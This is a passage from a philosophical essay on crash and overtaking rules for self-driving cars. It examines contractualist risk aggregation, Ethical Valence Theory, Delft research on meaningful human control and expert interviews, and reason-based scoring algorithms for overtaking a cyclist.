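There is also a more practical reason to judge from the scene, or at least from people's actual habits. Harsanyi's argument needs everyone to have an equal chance of being in each position, and they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life and is killed by debris from a passing aeroplane. Jeb had grounds for complaint even before the accident, because flying put him at risk without benefiting him. Someone who cycles everywhere is in a similar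 position under a rule that sends cars towards cyclists.

Contractualists can reply that Jeb should consider the broader principle that people may pursue their own goals even if this creates small risks for others, since he gains from living in a society that follows it. This is a reasonable defence of allowing flying or driving at all, but it gives only weak support to a particular crash rule, because people could keep almost all the benefits of self-driving cars under a rule that spared the cyclist.

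Compensation might make some risks easier to justify, but again it matters whether the risk is judged before or after the harm occurs. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the prospect-based theory cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices are owed a reasonable payment for the harm they suffer. If the manufacturer has already justified the rule to the cyclist by her prospects, it is unclear what her family can still complain about after the crash, though most people would think they have much to complain about.

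### Ten passengers on a bus

Suppose a bus is standing beyond the van in the crossing case, and each of its ten passengers faces a 0.03 risk of death if the car hits the van. Expected deaths from hitting the van rise from 0.28 to 0.58, almost twice the figure for braking. But each passenger's complaint is only 0.03, so the strongest complaint stays at 0.18 and the car still hits the van. It would do the same with a hundred passengers, even though expected deaths would be 3.28.

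Many philosophers regard results like this as the main objection to contractualism. In an example by Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred workers are in a field with an unexploded mine that will seriously injure one of them. Only one other person can disarm it, and that person will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each worker has only a 1 per cent chance of suffering it. Each worker's complaint is therefore a tenth as strong as that of the person who would catch pneumonia, so this reasoning favours leaving the mine in place.

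Contractualists can accept the conclusion and tell each bus passenger that nobody may ask one person to carry a large risk so that others can avoid a small one. This is persuasive when the small burden is a headache, but much less so when it is a 3 per cent risk of death, which is far greater than anyone accepts on an ordinary bus ride.

Another reply starts from a case by John Taurek. Five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide drowns everybody on the other. If lives can be added together, the lifeguard should save the five. But each of the six has the same complaint, so without adding, it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Many contractualists want to avoid this. They imagine one of the five objecting that a coin toss would be fair with one person on each rock, so tossing a coin here treats her as if she were not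 there. On this view, the claims of one swimmer on each rock cancel out, and the remaining claims decide in favour of the five.

This lets the number of people count only where complaints are equal, so it cannot help the bus passengers, whose complaints (0.03 each) are a sixth of the occupant's (0.18). Derek Parfit made the same point with a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. Comparing single complaints favours the one person, who would suffer a day longer. A contractualist might say that these two complaints are close enough to count as equal, so the million should be spared. But that reply doesn't extend to the bus passengers, because their complaints are much weaker than the occupant's.

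The most promising reply is partial aggregation, which lets many somewhat smaller harms outweigh a serious one but never lets trivial harms do so. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) considers how to extend this idea to risk and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk to many people, contrary to the most popular versions of both the prospect-based and the outcome-based view. A rule of this kind could count each bus passenger's 0.03 while ignoring the delay to the traffic behind.

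Allowing complaints to be added together has a drawback in the crossing case, even without the bus. The pedestrian's complaint of 0.09 and the occupant's of 0.18 total 0.27 against hitting the van, which is more than the cyclist's 0.24, so the car swerves towards the cyclist. If all complaints count in full, the sum for every manoeuvre is its expected deaths minus 0.01, so the procedure chooses the same manoeuvre as harm minimisation.

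Parfit proposed dropping the restriction to single people and saying instead that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. One invented way to build this into a planner is to square each person's risk before adding. This gives scores of 0.090 for braking, 0.058 for swerving left and 0.042 for swerving right, so the car swerves right, the lowest score, and hits the van. With ten people on the bus, the score for swerving right rises to 0.051 and the car still hits the van. With eighteen, it rises to 0.059 and the car swerves left. Squaring seems better than ignoring the passengers no matter how many there are, but contractualism gives no reason to square the risks rather than, for instance, cube them.

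### Ethical Valence Theory

Engineers need a procedure that a computer can finish in a fraction of a second. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) offers one that borrows from Scanlon. In its Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, and the claim is stronger when the likely injury is worse. The car compares claims person by person and does not add them up. A passenger may also claim some partiality, because she sees the car as acting on her behalf.

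Evans and colleagues depart from Scanlon in who applies his test. The designers, rather than the car, are supposed to determine beforehand whether anybody could reasonably reject a principle. The car, which Evans and colleagues do not consider a moral agent, acts on whatever principle the designers have installed. Evans and colleagues admit that this principle may or may not pass the test.

In the 2020 version, the procedure starts only in a dilemma, when every available action would break at least one of the car's duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey traffic rules. The car then stops planning in the ordinary way and compares claims.

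Each road user then receives a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to satisfy that person's claim. The paper's example ranks road users by age and position, from highest to lowest: young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young vehicle passengers, old vehicle passengers, adult pedestrians and adult vehicle passengers. "Young" means up to 18 and "old" means 65 or over. A vehicle with more high-ranking people takes precedence over one with fewer.

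The car estimates harm by multiplying the change in speed a person would undergo by a constant for vulnerability:

$$h = c_{vul} \cdot \lVert v_f - v_i \rVert, \qquad c_{vul} = \frac{1}{1 - P}$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_f$ are the person's velocities before and after the impact, and $P$ is the probability of a serious injury at that change in speed. A collision counts as severe above a limit taken from crash research, 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for people in a car that crashes head-on. For most actions, Evans and colleagues assume an 80 per cent chance of the intended result and a 10 per cent chance of each neighbouring result, and they average the harms using these probabilities as weights.

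Finally, the car chooses an action according to a *moral profile*. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the road user with the highest valence as long as the risk to its own passengers is not severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe.

### A worked decision

Evans and colleagues (2020) test both profiles on a car with one young and two adult passengers. It can hit another vehicle, which carries a young person and an old one, or a young pedestrian, or a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the other vehicle second and the car third. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the expected harms are:

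| Action | Car's passengers | People in the other vehicle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the other vehicle | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

In the second row, the passengers' 2.46 comes entirely from the chance that the car misses the pedestrian and hits the vehicle or the wall.

All the collisions exceed their limits. The altruistic profile therefore stops protecting the pedestrian and minimises harm to the passengers, so the car hits the pedestrian. The egoistic profile stops protecting the passengers, because the people who rank above them are in severe danger, and the car hits the wall. At half the speed, the impacts with the pedestrian and the wall both fall below the limits, and the choices are reversed:

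| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hit the pedestrian | Hit the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hit the wall | Hit the pedestrian |

A buyer who chose "altruism" might be surprised that her car runs over a child at 54 km/h. The profiles follow their definitions, but their names describe them only at low speed. The sharp limits are also a problem, because a tiny difference in speed that hardly changes anyone's injuries can change who is hit. The altruistic car hits the wall if the impact speed would be just under 7.78 metres per second and hits the pedestrian if it would be just over.

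Comparing complaints directly would avoid the reversal. Suppose a person's complaint against a manoeuvre is their expected harm from it minus the lowest expected harm they would face under any available manoeuvre. At the higher speed, the strongest complaints are 15.12 for hitting the vehicle, 11.00 for hitting the pedestrian and 10.18 for hitting the wall. At the lower speed, the paper's figures give 9.76, 3.95 and 3.74. Choosing the manoeuvre with the smallest of these sends the car into the wall at both speeds, without using anyone's rank. The margins are narrow, though, and this measure doesn't account for how many people are in each vehicle.

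In the crossing case, the ranking can matter more than the risk. Suppose a risk of death above 0.15 counts as severe, and the pedestrian ranks above the cyclist, who ranks above the occupant. The altruistic car chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest risk to the pedestrian among those that are not severe for the occupant. It swerves left and exposes the cyclist to a 0.24 risk of death, because her claim doesn't count once somebody outranks her. If the cyclist ranks first, the same car brakes. The egoistic car hits the van in either case, since that is the only manoeuvre without a severe risk to the pedestrian or the cyclist. A contractualist should find the altruistic car's swerve troubling, because the cyclist has a strong complaint that the procedure never considers.

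### The later version

Evans and colleagues (2023) removed some of these difficulties by turning valences into numerical weights that also affect ordinary driving. The planner already penalises coming close to other road users, and it now multiplies this penalty by each person's weight. When the car approaches someone with a stronger claim than its passengers, the larger penalty makes it slow down or leave more room. The theory can then justify how closely a car passes the cyclist on a normal day, when most of her risk arises.

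They also offer a choice of rules for dilemmas, the simplest of which minimises the weighted sum of expected harms. In the crossing case, if the others each have a weight of 1, the car steers towards the van instead of the cyclist once her weight exceeds about 1.08. Another rule adds a penalty for unequal harms.

A third rule, which they call contractarian, follows Rawls more than Scanlon. It keeps the car within the traffic code and forbids it to endanger people who had no part in creating the dilemma. Within those limits, it weights each person's expected harm by valence and minimises the largest weighted harm, as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. If the cyclist counts as uninvolved, the car may not swerve left, and with equal valences it hits the van because 0.18 is less than 0.30. When the car cannot bring the harms below the threshold, the valences can also determine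 whose safety has priority. This rule is much closer than either profile from 2020 to one the cyclist could accept, because an uninvolved cyclist stays protected even if another person outranks her.

### Whether valences rank people

An obvious objection is that valences bring back the social ranking that made the Moral Machine notorious, and the 2020 paper gives grounds for it. Evans and colleagues say in that paper that no specific criteria ought to inform a valence, and they mention socio-economic level and profession as possible criteria. Their example ranks people by age, although they also quote the German ethics commission's rejection of distinctions by age. They concede in their conclusion that the theory discriminates between road users.

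In 2023 they replied that a valence is meant to let vulnerability, fairness or liability change the decision when a comparison of physical harm would produce an unacceptable one, not to measure how popular somebody is. That is a better purpose, but it describes how well-meaning designers would use valences, and nothing in the calculation prevents a different designer from entering income.

Scanlon's test can supply the missing limit. If a car ranks an old passenger below a young one, she can object that it treats her life as worth less, just as someone can object to a principle that assigns burdens by race. She can object even if a random choice would have given her the same risk. An occupant ranked below a pedestrian has a weaker objection, because the designer can point to the crash structure and airbags that protect him. Valences for kinds of road user may therefore pass the test, even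 though valences for kinds of person fail it.

But if vulnerability is the reason for the ranking, the harm estimate should already include it. In the worked example, the formula treats a person on foot and a person in a car almost the same. At the higher speed, a direct hit scores 15.71 for the pedestrian, and hitting the wall scores 15.80 for the passengers. The valence compensates for this. A better injury model would protect the pedestrian without ranking anyone, and valences could then cover considerations other than physical harm, such as fairness.

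### Acceptable to the public or justifiable to each person

Evans and colleagues say they want to measure whether a car's decisions are socially acceptable, not to establish what morality requires. They argue that self-driving cars can save lives only if people use them, and that people will not use a car whose behaviour offends them. They borrow Leben's phrase "morally superior robot villains" for machines that follow a pure moral theory against everyone's expectations. They also accept that public opinion can be prejudiced, so they want a car that is acceptable enough to earn trust and moral enough not to follow people's worst inclinations.

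This is a sensible aim for a company. Keeping claims separate from valences, instead of mixing them into a single weight, lets an auditor set all the valences equal, run the same scene again, and find out whether public opinion or physical harm determined the manoeuvre.

The problem is that the theory adds up people's opinions when setting the valences, even though it does not add up their claims at the crossing. If researchers derive the ranks from surveys, a large majority can lower the rank of a small group, and the car will then act on that rank every time it meets one of them. Members of the group do not get the individual consideration that Scanlon's test requires. Suppose that most respondents are irritated by cyclists and rank them last. The resulting rule would be acceptable by the survey's measure, but any cyclist could still reasonably reject it.

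Designers could limit surveys to finding out which considerations people think are relevant, and then check each proposed valence against what the lowest-ranked person could say about it. Evans and colleagues leave room for this by asking designers to search for justifiable principles. They do not explain how to do it, and their two profiles from 2020 suggest that it is easy to skip.

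## Making the car respond to human reasons

Designers who want to test a rule against a cyclist's reasons have to find out what those reasons are, and then make sure that the car acts on them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have worked on both tasks under the name "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and several governments demanded that people, not software, stay in control of lethal decisions and answer for them.

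The demand for meaningful human control was popular but vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that having a person present is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the decision, but has too little information and too few options to control it. The paper defines meaningful control by two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

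### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published that theory in 1998. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic man may see that he ought to help somebody in the street and still be unable to leave the house, so his process fails this test. The process is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it, knowing that it affects other people and that they may blame her for the results. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the toss as her method, so she cannot blame the coin for the result.

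Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so their tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results in the cases that arise do not prove that a machine meets this condition, because it must also behave correctly if the facts or the reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It relied on the background, since most of the wolves stood in snow, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

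A car could fail in the same way. Suppose its software leaves cyclists plenty of room, but only because it has learned to react to the reflective jackets that most cyclists in the training data wore, rather than to cyclists' vulnerability. It could pass every test in which the cyclists wore those jackets and still drive too close to a cyclist in a dark coat.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Nobody has to be steering at the time of the crash, because responsibility can come from an earlier choice, as it does when a drunk driver is responsible because she chose to drink.

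The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group satisfies the condition. A driverless taxi company would have the same problem if its engineers knew that the cars detected cyclists poorly at dusk, but the manager who scheduled the evening service and accepted responsibility for it did not.

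Engineers can sometimes meet the conditions without changing the software. If a car cannot interact safely with cyclists, a city can give self-driving cars a separate lane, so that the reasons the car would fail to track never arise. An expert in a later Delft study objected that such lanes could restrict access and disadvantage some groups.

### Whose reasons, and how close to the action

Tracking requires a car to respond to human reasons, but its definition doesn't specify whose. A car can therefore ignore its passenger and still be under meaningful control if it responds to the relevant reasons of its designers or of legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect self-driving cars to follow every traffic rule and sometimes unwritten conventions, but not one driver's personal interpretation of them.

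Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, develop the tracking condition for cars that a person and a computer take turns to drive, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. They order reasons by how close they are to the action, from general values to the intention of the moment. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, use this ordering with four levels. For a car stuck behind a cyclist, the levels might look like this:

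| Level | What the reasons concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Moral values, laws and social expectations | Oncoming drivers rely on others not to cross the centre line |
| Strategic | The goals of the whole trip | The passenger wants to be at work by nine |
| Tactical | A manoeuvre in the present situation | The other lane is empty, so this is the time to overtake |
| Operational | Physical control from moment to moment | The car is drifting and needs a small correction |

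Normative reasons usually come from people far from the car, such as legislators and the public, while the other reasons usually come from people close to it, such as its occupants.

According to Suryana and colleagues, the car in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's model responds to the closest reasons unless more distant values override them. The car therefore follows the passenger's wish to overtake unless something like the cyclist's safety or the law overrides it. But this ordering describes where a reason enters the decision, not how much it should count. Somebody still has to decide which values override a passenger's wish and what happens when those values conflict.

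Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes reasons that motivate people, such as a passenger's hurry, from reasons that justify what they do. Suryana and colleagues look for the justifying kind. Veluwenkamp also objects that tracking is incompatible with theories on which reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for everybody. If a cyclist's danger gives everyone a reason to give her space, it makes little sense to ask whose reason it is. Asking different people for their reasons is still a good way to discover considerations that an engineer would miss.

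### Interviews with eighteen experts

Suryana and colleagues wanted to know which reasons a car should respond to in ordinary traffic. They invited 35 specialists, found through their professional networks and referrals, and interviewed the 18 who accepted. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, in fields that included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel.

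The interviewer first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. The researchers split the answers into single statements, separated what the car should do from the reason for doing it, and grouped the reasons into thirteen categories. They also recorded the levels of driving behaviour at which each category came up:

| Category | Example of what experts wanted | Levels |
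|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obey signals, like a predictable "good driver" | Normative, tactical, operational |
| Social appropriateness | Drive politely and avoid threatening movements | Normative, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic smooth to reduce emissions | Normative, strategic |
| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | Normative, strategic, tactical |
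| Efficiency | Make progress without needless hesitation | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers come to trust | Strategic, tactical |
| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Safety | Leave extra room where the view is blocked | All four |
| Interaction management | Infer what others intend and signal clearly | Normative, strategic, tactical |
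| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Strategic, tactical |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the surroundings | Operational |
| Control transition | Warn a driver in good time before handing over | Operational |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not depend on a driver staying alert | Operational |

Some of these categories conflict. One expert explained that a Dutch cyclist usually keeps going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to crossing, while in California the same behaviour could seem immoral. The expert concluded that a car should adapt to local expectations about giving way. Another thought that a car should obey traffic law at roundabouts even where local drivers do not. The last two categories in the table matter mainly for cars that still need a human driver as a fallback.

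No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, which suggests that more interviews with similar people would have added little. But at least four categories each rest on a single expert's remarks, which is enough to list a consideration but not to show that experts generally share it.

The four levels are less well supported. Members of the team sorted the statements independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The researchers resolved every difference by discussion. Another team with the same transcripts might well have sorted the strategic and operational reasons differently, so an engineer should not build software that depends on telling these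 levels apart.

### Overtaking on a double yellow line

The experts then watched a video of a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. Suryana and colleagues describe the car coming up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed on a road where a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The opposite lane is empty. At its current speed the car would arrive on time in 20 minutes, so following the cyclist all the way would add another 20.

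Many experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist because its makers program it to obey the law, or that the driver would lose patience and take over. When asked for their reasons, several also said what the car *should* do. Only one, the specialist in law, said it should stay behind the cyclist. At least six said it should overtake, including one who had earlier recommended following traffic rules whenever moral guidance is unclear. They argued that staying behind could make the cyclist nervous, frustrate drivers in the queue and lead to risky behaviour. Experts cited safety both as a reason not to enter the other lane and as a reason not to hold up traffic.

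Finally, the experts ranked what three people want in this situation. One declined, on the grounds that legal and safety obligations should determine the car's behaviour. The other 17 answered as follows:

| Whose aim | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist, who wants a safe gap | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| The policymaker, who put the lines there for public safety | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| The passenger, who wants to be on time | 0 | 7 | 10 |

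Suryana and colleagues derive an order of priority from these rankings and the experts' explanations. The safety of the most vulnerable road users always comes before the interests of better-protected people. The car should obey the law by default but may depart from it if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm a collective interest, as long as safety is fully maintained. Any departure must serve the public, not just the occupants' convenience. Comfort, efficiency and the environment count only when they do not conflict with the safety of vulnerable people.

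The order gives a plausible answer for the cyclist on the double yellow line. The car may pass if the other lane is clear, it can leave her enough room, and passing helps her or the traffic behind. D'Amato and colleagues would have the car wait, because no collision is imminent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a car always to obey every traffic rule, which would also mean waiting. People who accept the tracking condition can therefore still disagree about whether the car should cross the line.

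Two of the order's terms need more work before a planner could use them. "Fully maintained" safety needs a risk limit, as does a ban on endangering uninvolved people, because no overtaking manoeuvre is free of risk. The interviews do not suggest a limit. The requirement to serve the public is also too easy to satisfy. When a passenger is late and three cars are waiting behind, overtaking serves both her convenience and the public, so a company could justify almost any overtaking by pointing to the queue.

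The order also goes further than the experts' ranking supports. The experts compared a cyclist's safety with a passenger's punctuality, not with the passenger's safety, and unsurprisingly nobody put punctuality first. One expert who ranked the cyclist first had said earlier that the car should protect its occupants in uncertain situations.

In the crossing case, following the order literally means the car hits the van, as it does under the altruistic setting of the ethical knob, because that puts the least combined risk on the pedestrian and the cyclist. The car would do this even if the occupant's risk were 0.90 instead of 0.18. Suryana and colleagues derived the order for overtaking a cyclist and say that other situations need further study. An emergency in which the occupant may die is a clear example.

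### Experts, understanding and bad reasons

The researchers chose the eighteen experts for their knowledge of self-driving cars, not to represent the people the cars affect, though some of them probably cycle. Three said that a cyclist may feel stressed when a car follows closely without passing. This was one of the better arguments for crossing the line, but the study did not check it with cyclists. Some may prefer a car that keeps its distance behind them to one that passes where overtaking is forbidden. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their sample reflects mainly Western views and suggest adding regulators, insurers and urban planners. Cyclists and pedestrians should be included too. Experts would still be needed to raise questions that few cyclists would think of, such as what a car should do when a sensor fails.

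Another worry is that a car can match people's reasons without understanding them. The tracking condition partly addresses this by ruling out lucky matches, such as the car that reacts to reflective jackets. Beyond that, the theory does not require the car to understand anything, because the tracing condition assigns the understanding to a person. This fits the view of Evans and colleagues that machines cannot make ethical decisions. In practice, it is difficult to show that a car would still respond correctly in situations nobody has tested. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the car's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, but they accept that someone will have to set a reasonable threshold for its reliability. For an end-to-end network, testers could vary one feature of a scene at a time, such as the cyclist's clothing, and see whether the car changes its behaviour for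 the wrong reason.

The theory gives less guidance on which reasons are good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. In their example, a commander gains a military advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is unlawful, but it meets both conditions for control because the weapon does what the commander wants and she is clearly to blame.

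A taxi company could satisfy these conditions just as easily. Suppose its managers decide that cars should pass cyclists at half a metre to save time, the software does this reliably, and the managers understand the danger and accept that people will blame them. The only benefit to the cyclists is that they have someone to sue. That is valuable and would deter many companies from making such a decision, but it doesn't make the decision right.

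Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that meaningful control is necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They add that the word "relevant" in the tracking condition already requires a moral judgement about whose reasons count. This is true, but that judgement has to come from outside the condition. Contractualism could supply it by asking whether the company could justify the half-metre gap to the cyclist.

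### Starting from conflicts

Suryana and colleagues collect reasons and then rank them. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) start instead with situations in which the car cannot satisfy all of its goals. They want designers to find these situations before the car is on the road. They describe each road user by goals, beliefs and available actions. A conflict arises when, given what the car believes, no course of action clearly satisfies the goals better than the others.

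A car's beliefs can be wrong, so it may miss a real conflict or detect one that does not exist. Suppose a car aims to save time and avoid making cyclists uncomfortable, but cannot detect discomfort. It passes close to a cyclist and frightens her without registering a problem. Rakow and colleagues show that designers can remove the conflict in three ways. They can improve the car's beliefs by teaching it to recognise signs of discomfort, limit its actions by disabling close passes, or change its goals by giving less weight to travel time. Disabling close passes seems best here because it works even when the car misreads the cyclist.

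To find such conflicts, developers start with cautious assumptions about what people value, simulate encounters, and show the problematic ones to the people concerned. Cyclists might explain that they mind splashing water or noise as much as the distance. Complaints once the car is in service provide a further check. If the car recorded only its distance and speed, developers may be unable to tell why a cyclist felt intimidated, so they can add road conditions to the record. This procedure addresses the main weakness of the expert interviews, but Rakow and colleagues describe it without reporting a trial.

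Rakow and colleagues also let priorities vary with the situation. Manufacturers already define the roads, weather and speeds in which a car can operate safely. Their proposal would add which goals the car may trade against each other in those conditions, and when it must hand the decision to somebody else. In their motorway example, the car may balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic by itself. But the driver has set a limit of 20 per cent extra travel time, and if the car is 85 per cent confident that the trip will exceed it, the car asks the driver what to do.

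It remains unclear how often a car may neglect a value before it counts as misaligned. Rakow and colleagues suggest one possible pattern, in which environmental concerns take priority over efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A quota like this is reasonable for emissions, because a tonne saved on one road makes up for a tonne emitted on another. It would be a poor way to protect cyclists, because giving one cyclist enough room does not protect the next.

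Their treatment of emergencies is less convincing. In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article about the same work, a dog runs into the road, and the car can swerve into oncoming traffic, hit a roadside barrier or injure the dog. In the article, the only risk of the first two options is material damage. But a head-on collision can kill people, and the German ethics commission put protecting people above protecting animals.

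Handing the decision to a person doesn't help in the crossing case, because nobody could understand the scene and answer in time. Rakow and colleagues therefore have the car prepare a fallback manoeuvre and carry it out if no answer arrives. Somebody has to choose that manoeuvre in advance, so the car still needs a crash rule.

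## Scoring manoeuvres by the reasons of driver, cyclist and lawmaker

A self-driving car stuck behind a slow cyclist doesn't need a crash rule, because it has time to compare several manoeuvres. To weigh "leave the cyclist enough room" against "do not cross the line", its planner needs both on a common numerical scale. The expert interviews at Delft produced a list of reasons and a rough order of priority, but no such scale. In 2025 the same research group published two algorithms that attempt to provide one. The supervision algorithm monitors how well the car's behaviour suits each party and triggers a search for a new path when any party's score falls too low. The scoring algorithm ranks several candidate trajectories.

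Both deal with a car that could overtake only by breaking the law. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) takes its case from a real incident in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road with a double solid yellow line, while a human driver overtook illegally. In the paper's simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, about walking pace, on a rural road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h speed limit and no oncoming traffic. Following the cyclist for a kilometre would take 12 minutes, instead of two at the speed limit.

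The algorithms represent three parties. The driver, meaning whoever is in the car, wants to avoid delay. The cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. The lawmaker, whom the researchers call the policymaker, wants the car to stay in its lane. Each party has a satisfaction score between 0 (completely dissatisfied) and 1 (fully satisfied).

### When the car looks for another path

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* describes the supervision algorithm. With its thresholds filled in, the scores are:

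$$R_{\text{law}} = e^{-kx} \qquad R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-k(t_{12}-10)} \qquad R_{\text{cyclist}} = e^{-k(8-d)} \cdot e^{-k(t_8-5)}$$

Here $x$ is the car's distance past the centre line and $d$ is its distance from the cyclist, both in metres. $t_{12}$ and $t_8$ are the total seconds it has spent within 12 and 8 metres of her. The constant $k$, which sets how fast a score falls, is 0.2 throughout. Each exponential counts as 1 until the car crosses the relevant threshold. For example, the driver is fully satisfied for the first ten seconds of close following, and whenever the car is more than 12 metres from the cyclist.

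The paper prints the cyclist's distance term with its sign reversed, so her score would rise to about 4 when the car came within a metre of her. In the simulation her score falls as the car gets close, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed equation. Suryana and colleagues print the term correctly in the paper on the scoring algorithm. The sign is still reversed in Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), which includes both algorithms.

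The planner's cost function includes length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules. It normally assigns such a high cost to entering the far side of the centre line that the planner treats that side much like an obstacle. The supervision algorithm checks the three scores at every step. If any drops below 0.7, the planner searches again and may temporarily lower the cost of the forbidden lane.

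Without supervision, the simulated car followed the cyclist, stopping and starting, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The lawmaker's score stayed at 1, the cyclist's fluctuated and declined, and the driver's fell almost to zero. With supervision, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then found a path through the oncoming lane, and the car reached its goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and lawmaker's scores dipped during the pass, and all three scores returned to 1 afterwards.

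Because the algorithm checks each party separately, a high score for the driver cannot offset a low one for the cyclist. A contractualist would approve of that. But the check only flags problems and, according to the paper, does not resolve conflicts between the parties. The paper leaves the choice among alternative paths to future work. In the simulation, because the driver had waited 11.5 seconds, the planner settled the conflict by lowering the penalty for breaking the traffic rule.

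Read literally, the rule would also trigger another search at a bad moment, while the car was alongside the cyclist in the wrong lane. Her score falls below 0.7 when the car comes within about 6.2 metres of her, which is unavoidable when it passes her on a road seven metres wide.

### What the constants do

The thresholds of 8 and 12 metres and of 5 and 10 seconds draw on studies of cyclists' and drivers' behaviour. The constant $k$ has no such source. Using one value for every score makes a metre of missing space count exactly as much as a second of extra waiting, since each lowers a score to 0.82. But a car can only be a few metres too close, while a wait can continue for minutes:

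| Situation | Whose score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Car is 1 metre inside the cyclist's 8 metres | Cyclist | 0.82 |
| Car passes at 2 metres | Cyclist | 0.30 |
| Car passes at half a metre | Cyclist | 0.22 |
| Car touches the cyclist | Cyclist | 0.20 |
| Car follows for 10 seconds too long | Driver | 0.14 |

The cyclist's scores leave out her discomfort at being followed. By these formulas, ten seconds of impatience are worse for the driver than a collision is for the cyclist. The car would not hit her on purpose, because the planner separately forbids collisions. But the formulas barely distinguish between passes that miss her. A pass at half a metre is frightening and one at two metres usually isn't, yet their scores differ by only 0.08.

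The lawmaker's score is lenient too. If we measure from the car's centre, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres past the line and scores 0.705. It could drive there for the whole journey without the lawmaker's score triggering the alarm.

The driver's score has a different fault: it measures close following instead of delay. If the car stays 13 metres behind the cyclist, all three scores remain at 1 while she is on the road, although the passenger is travelling at walking pace. A planner that only had to keep the scores high could therefore stay that far behind her and make the passenger an hour late. Comparing the car's progress with the time the trip should take would fix this.

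To justify the exponential curves, the paper cites a finding by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people give too much weight to low probabilities and too little to high ones. Because that finding is about probabilities, it is little evidence of how a cyclist's unease grows as the gap to the car shrinks. The paper presents the equations as adjustable and recommends basing the thresholds on more data from people.

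### Ranking four trajectories

The scoring algorithm takes over once a score has fallen below 0.7 and the planner has produced several alternatives. It gives each trajectory $T$ a total:

$$S(T) = B(w) \sum_i w_i \sum_b \alpha_{ib}\, F_{ib}(T)$$

$F_{ib}$ measures how well the trajectory satisfies reason $b$ of party $i$, averaged over the whole trajectory. $\alpha_{ib}$ is how important that reason is to the party, and $w_i$ is how much the party counts, with the weights $w_i$ adding to 1. $B$ is a balance term that lowers the total when the weights are unequal. In the simulation each party has a single reason, so the inner sum is one score per party. The curves are the same as before, with $k$ again at 0.2, but the paper does not give the thresholds.

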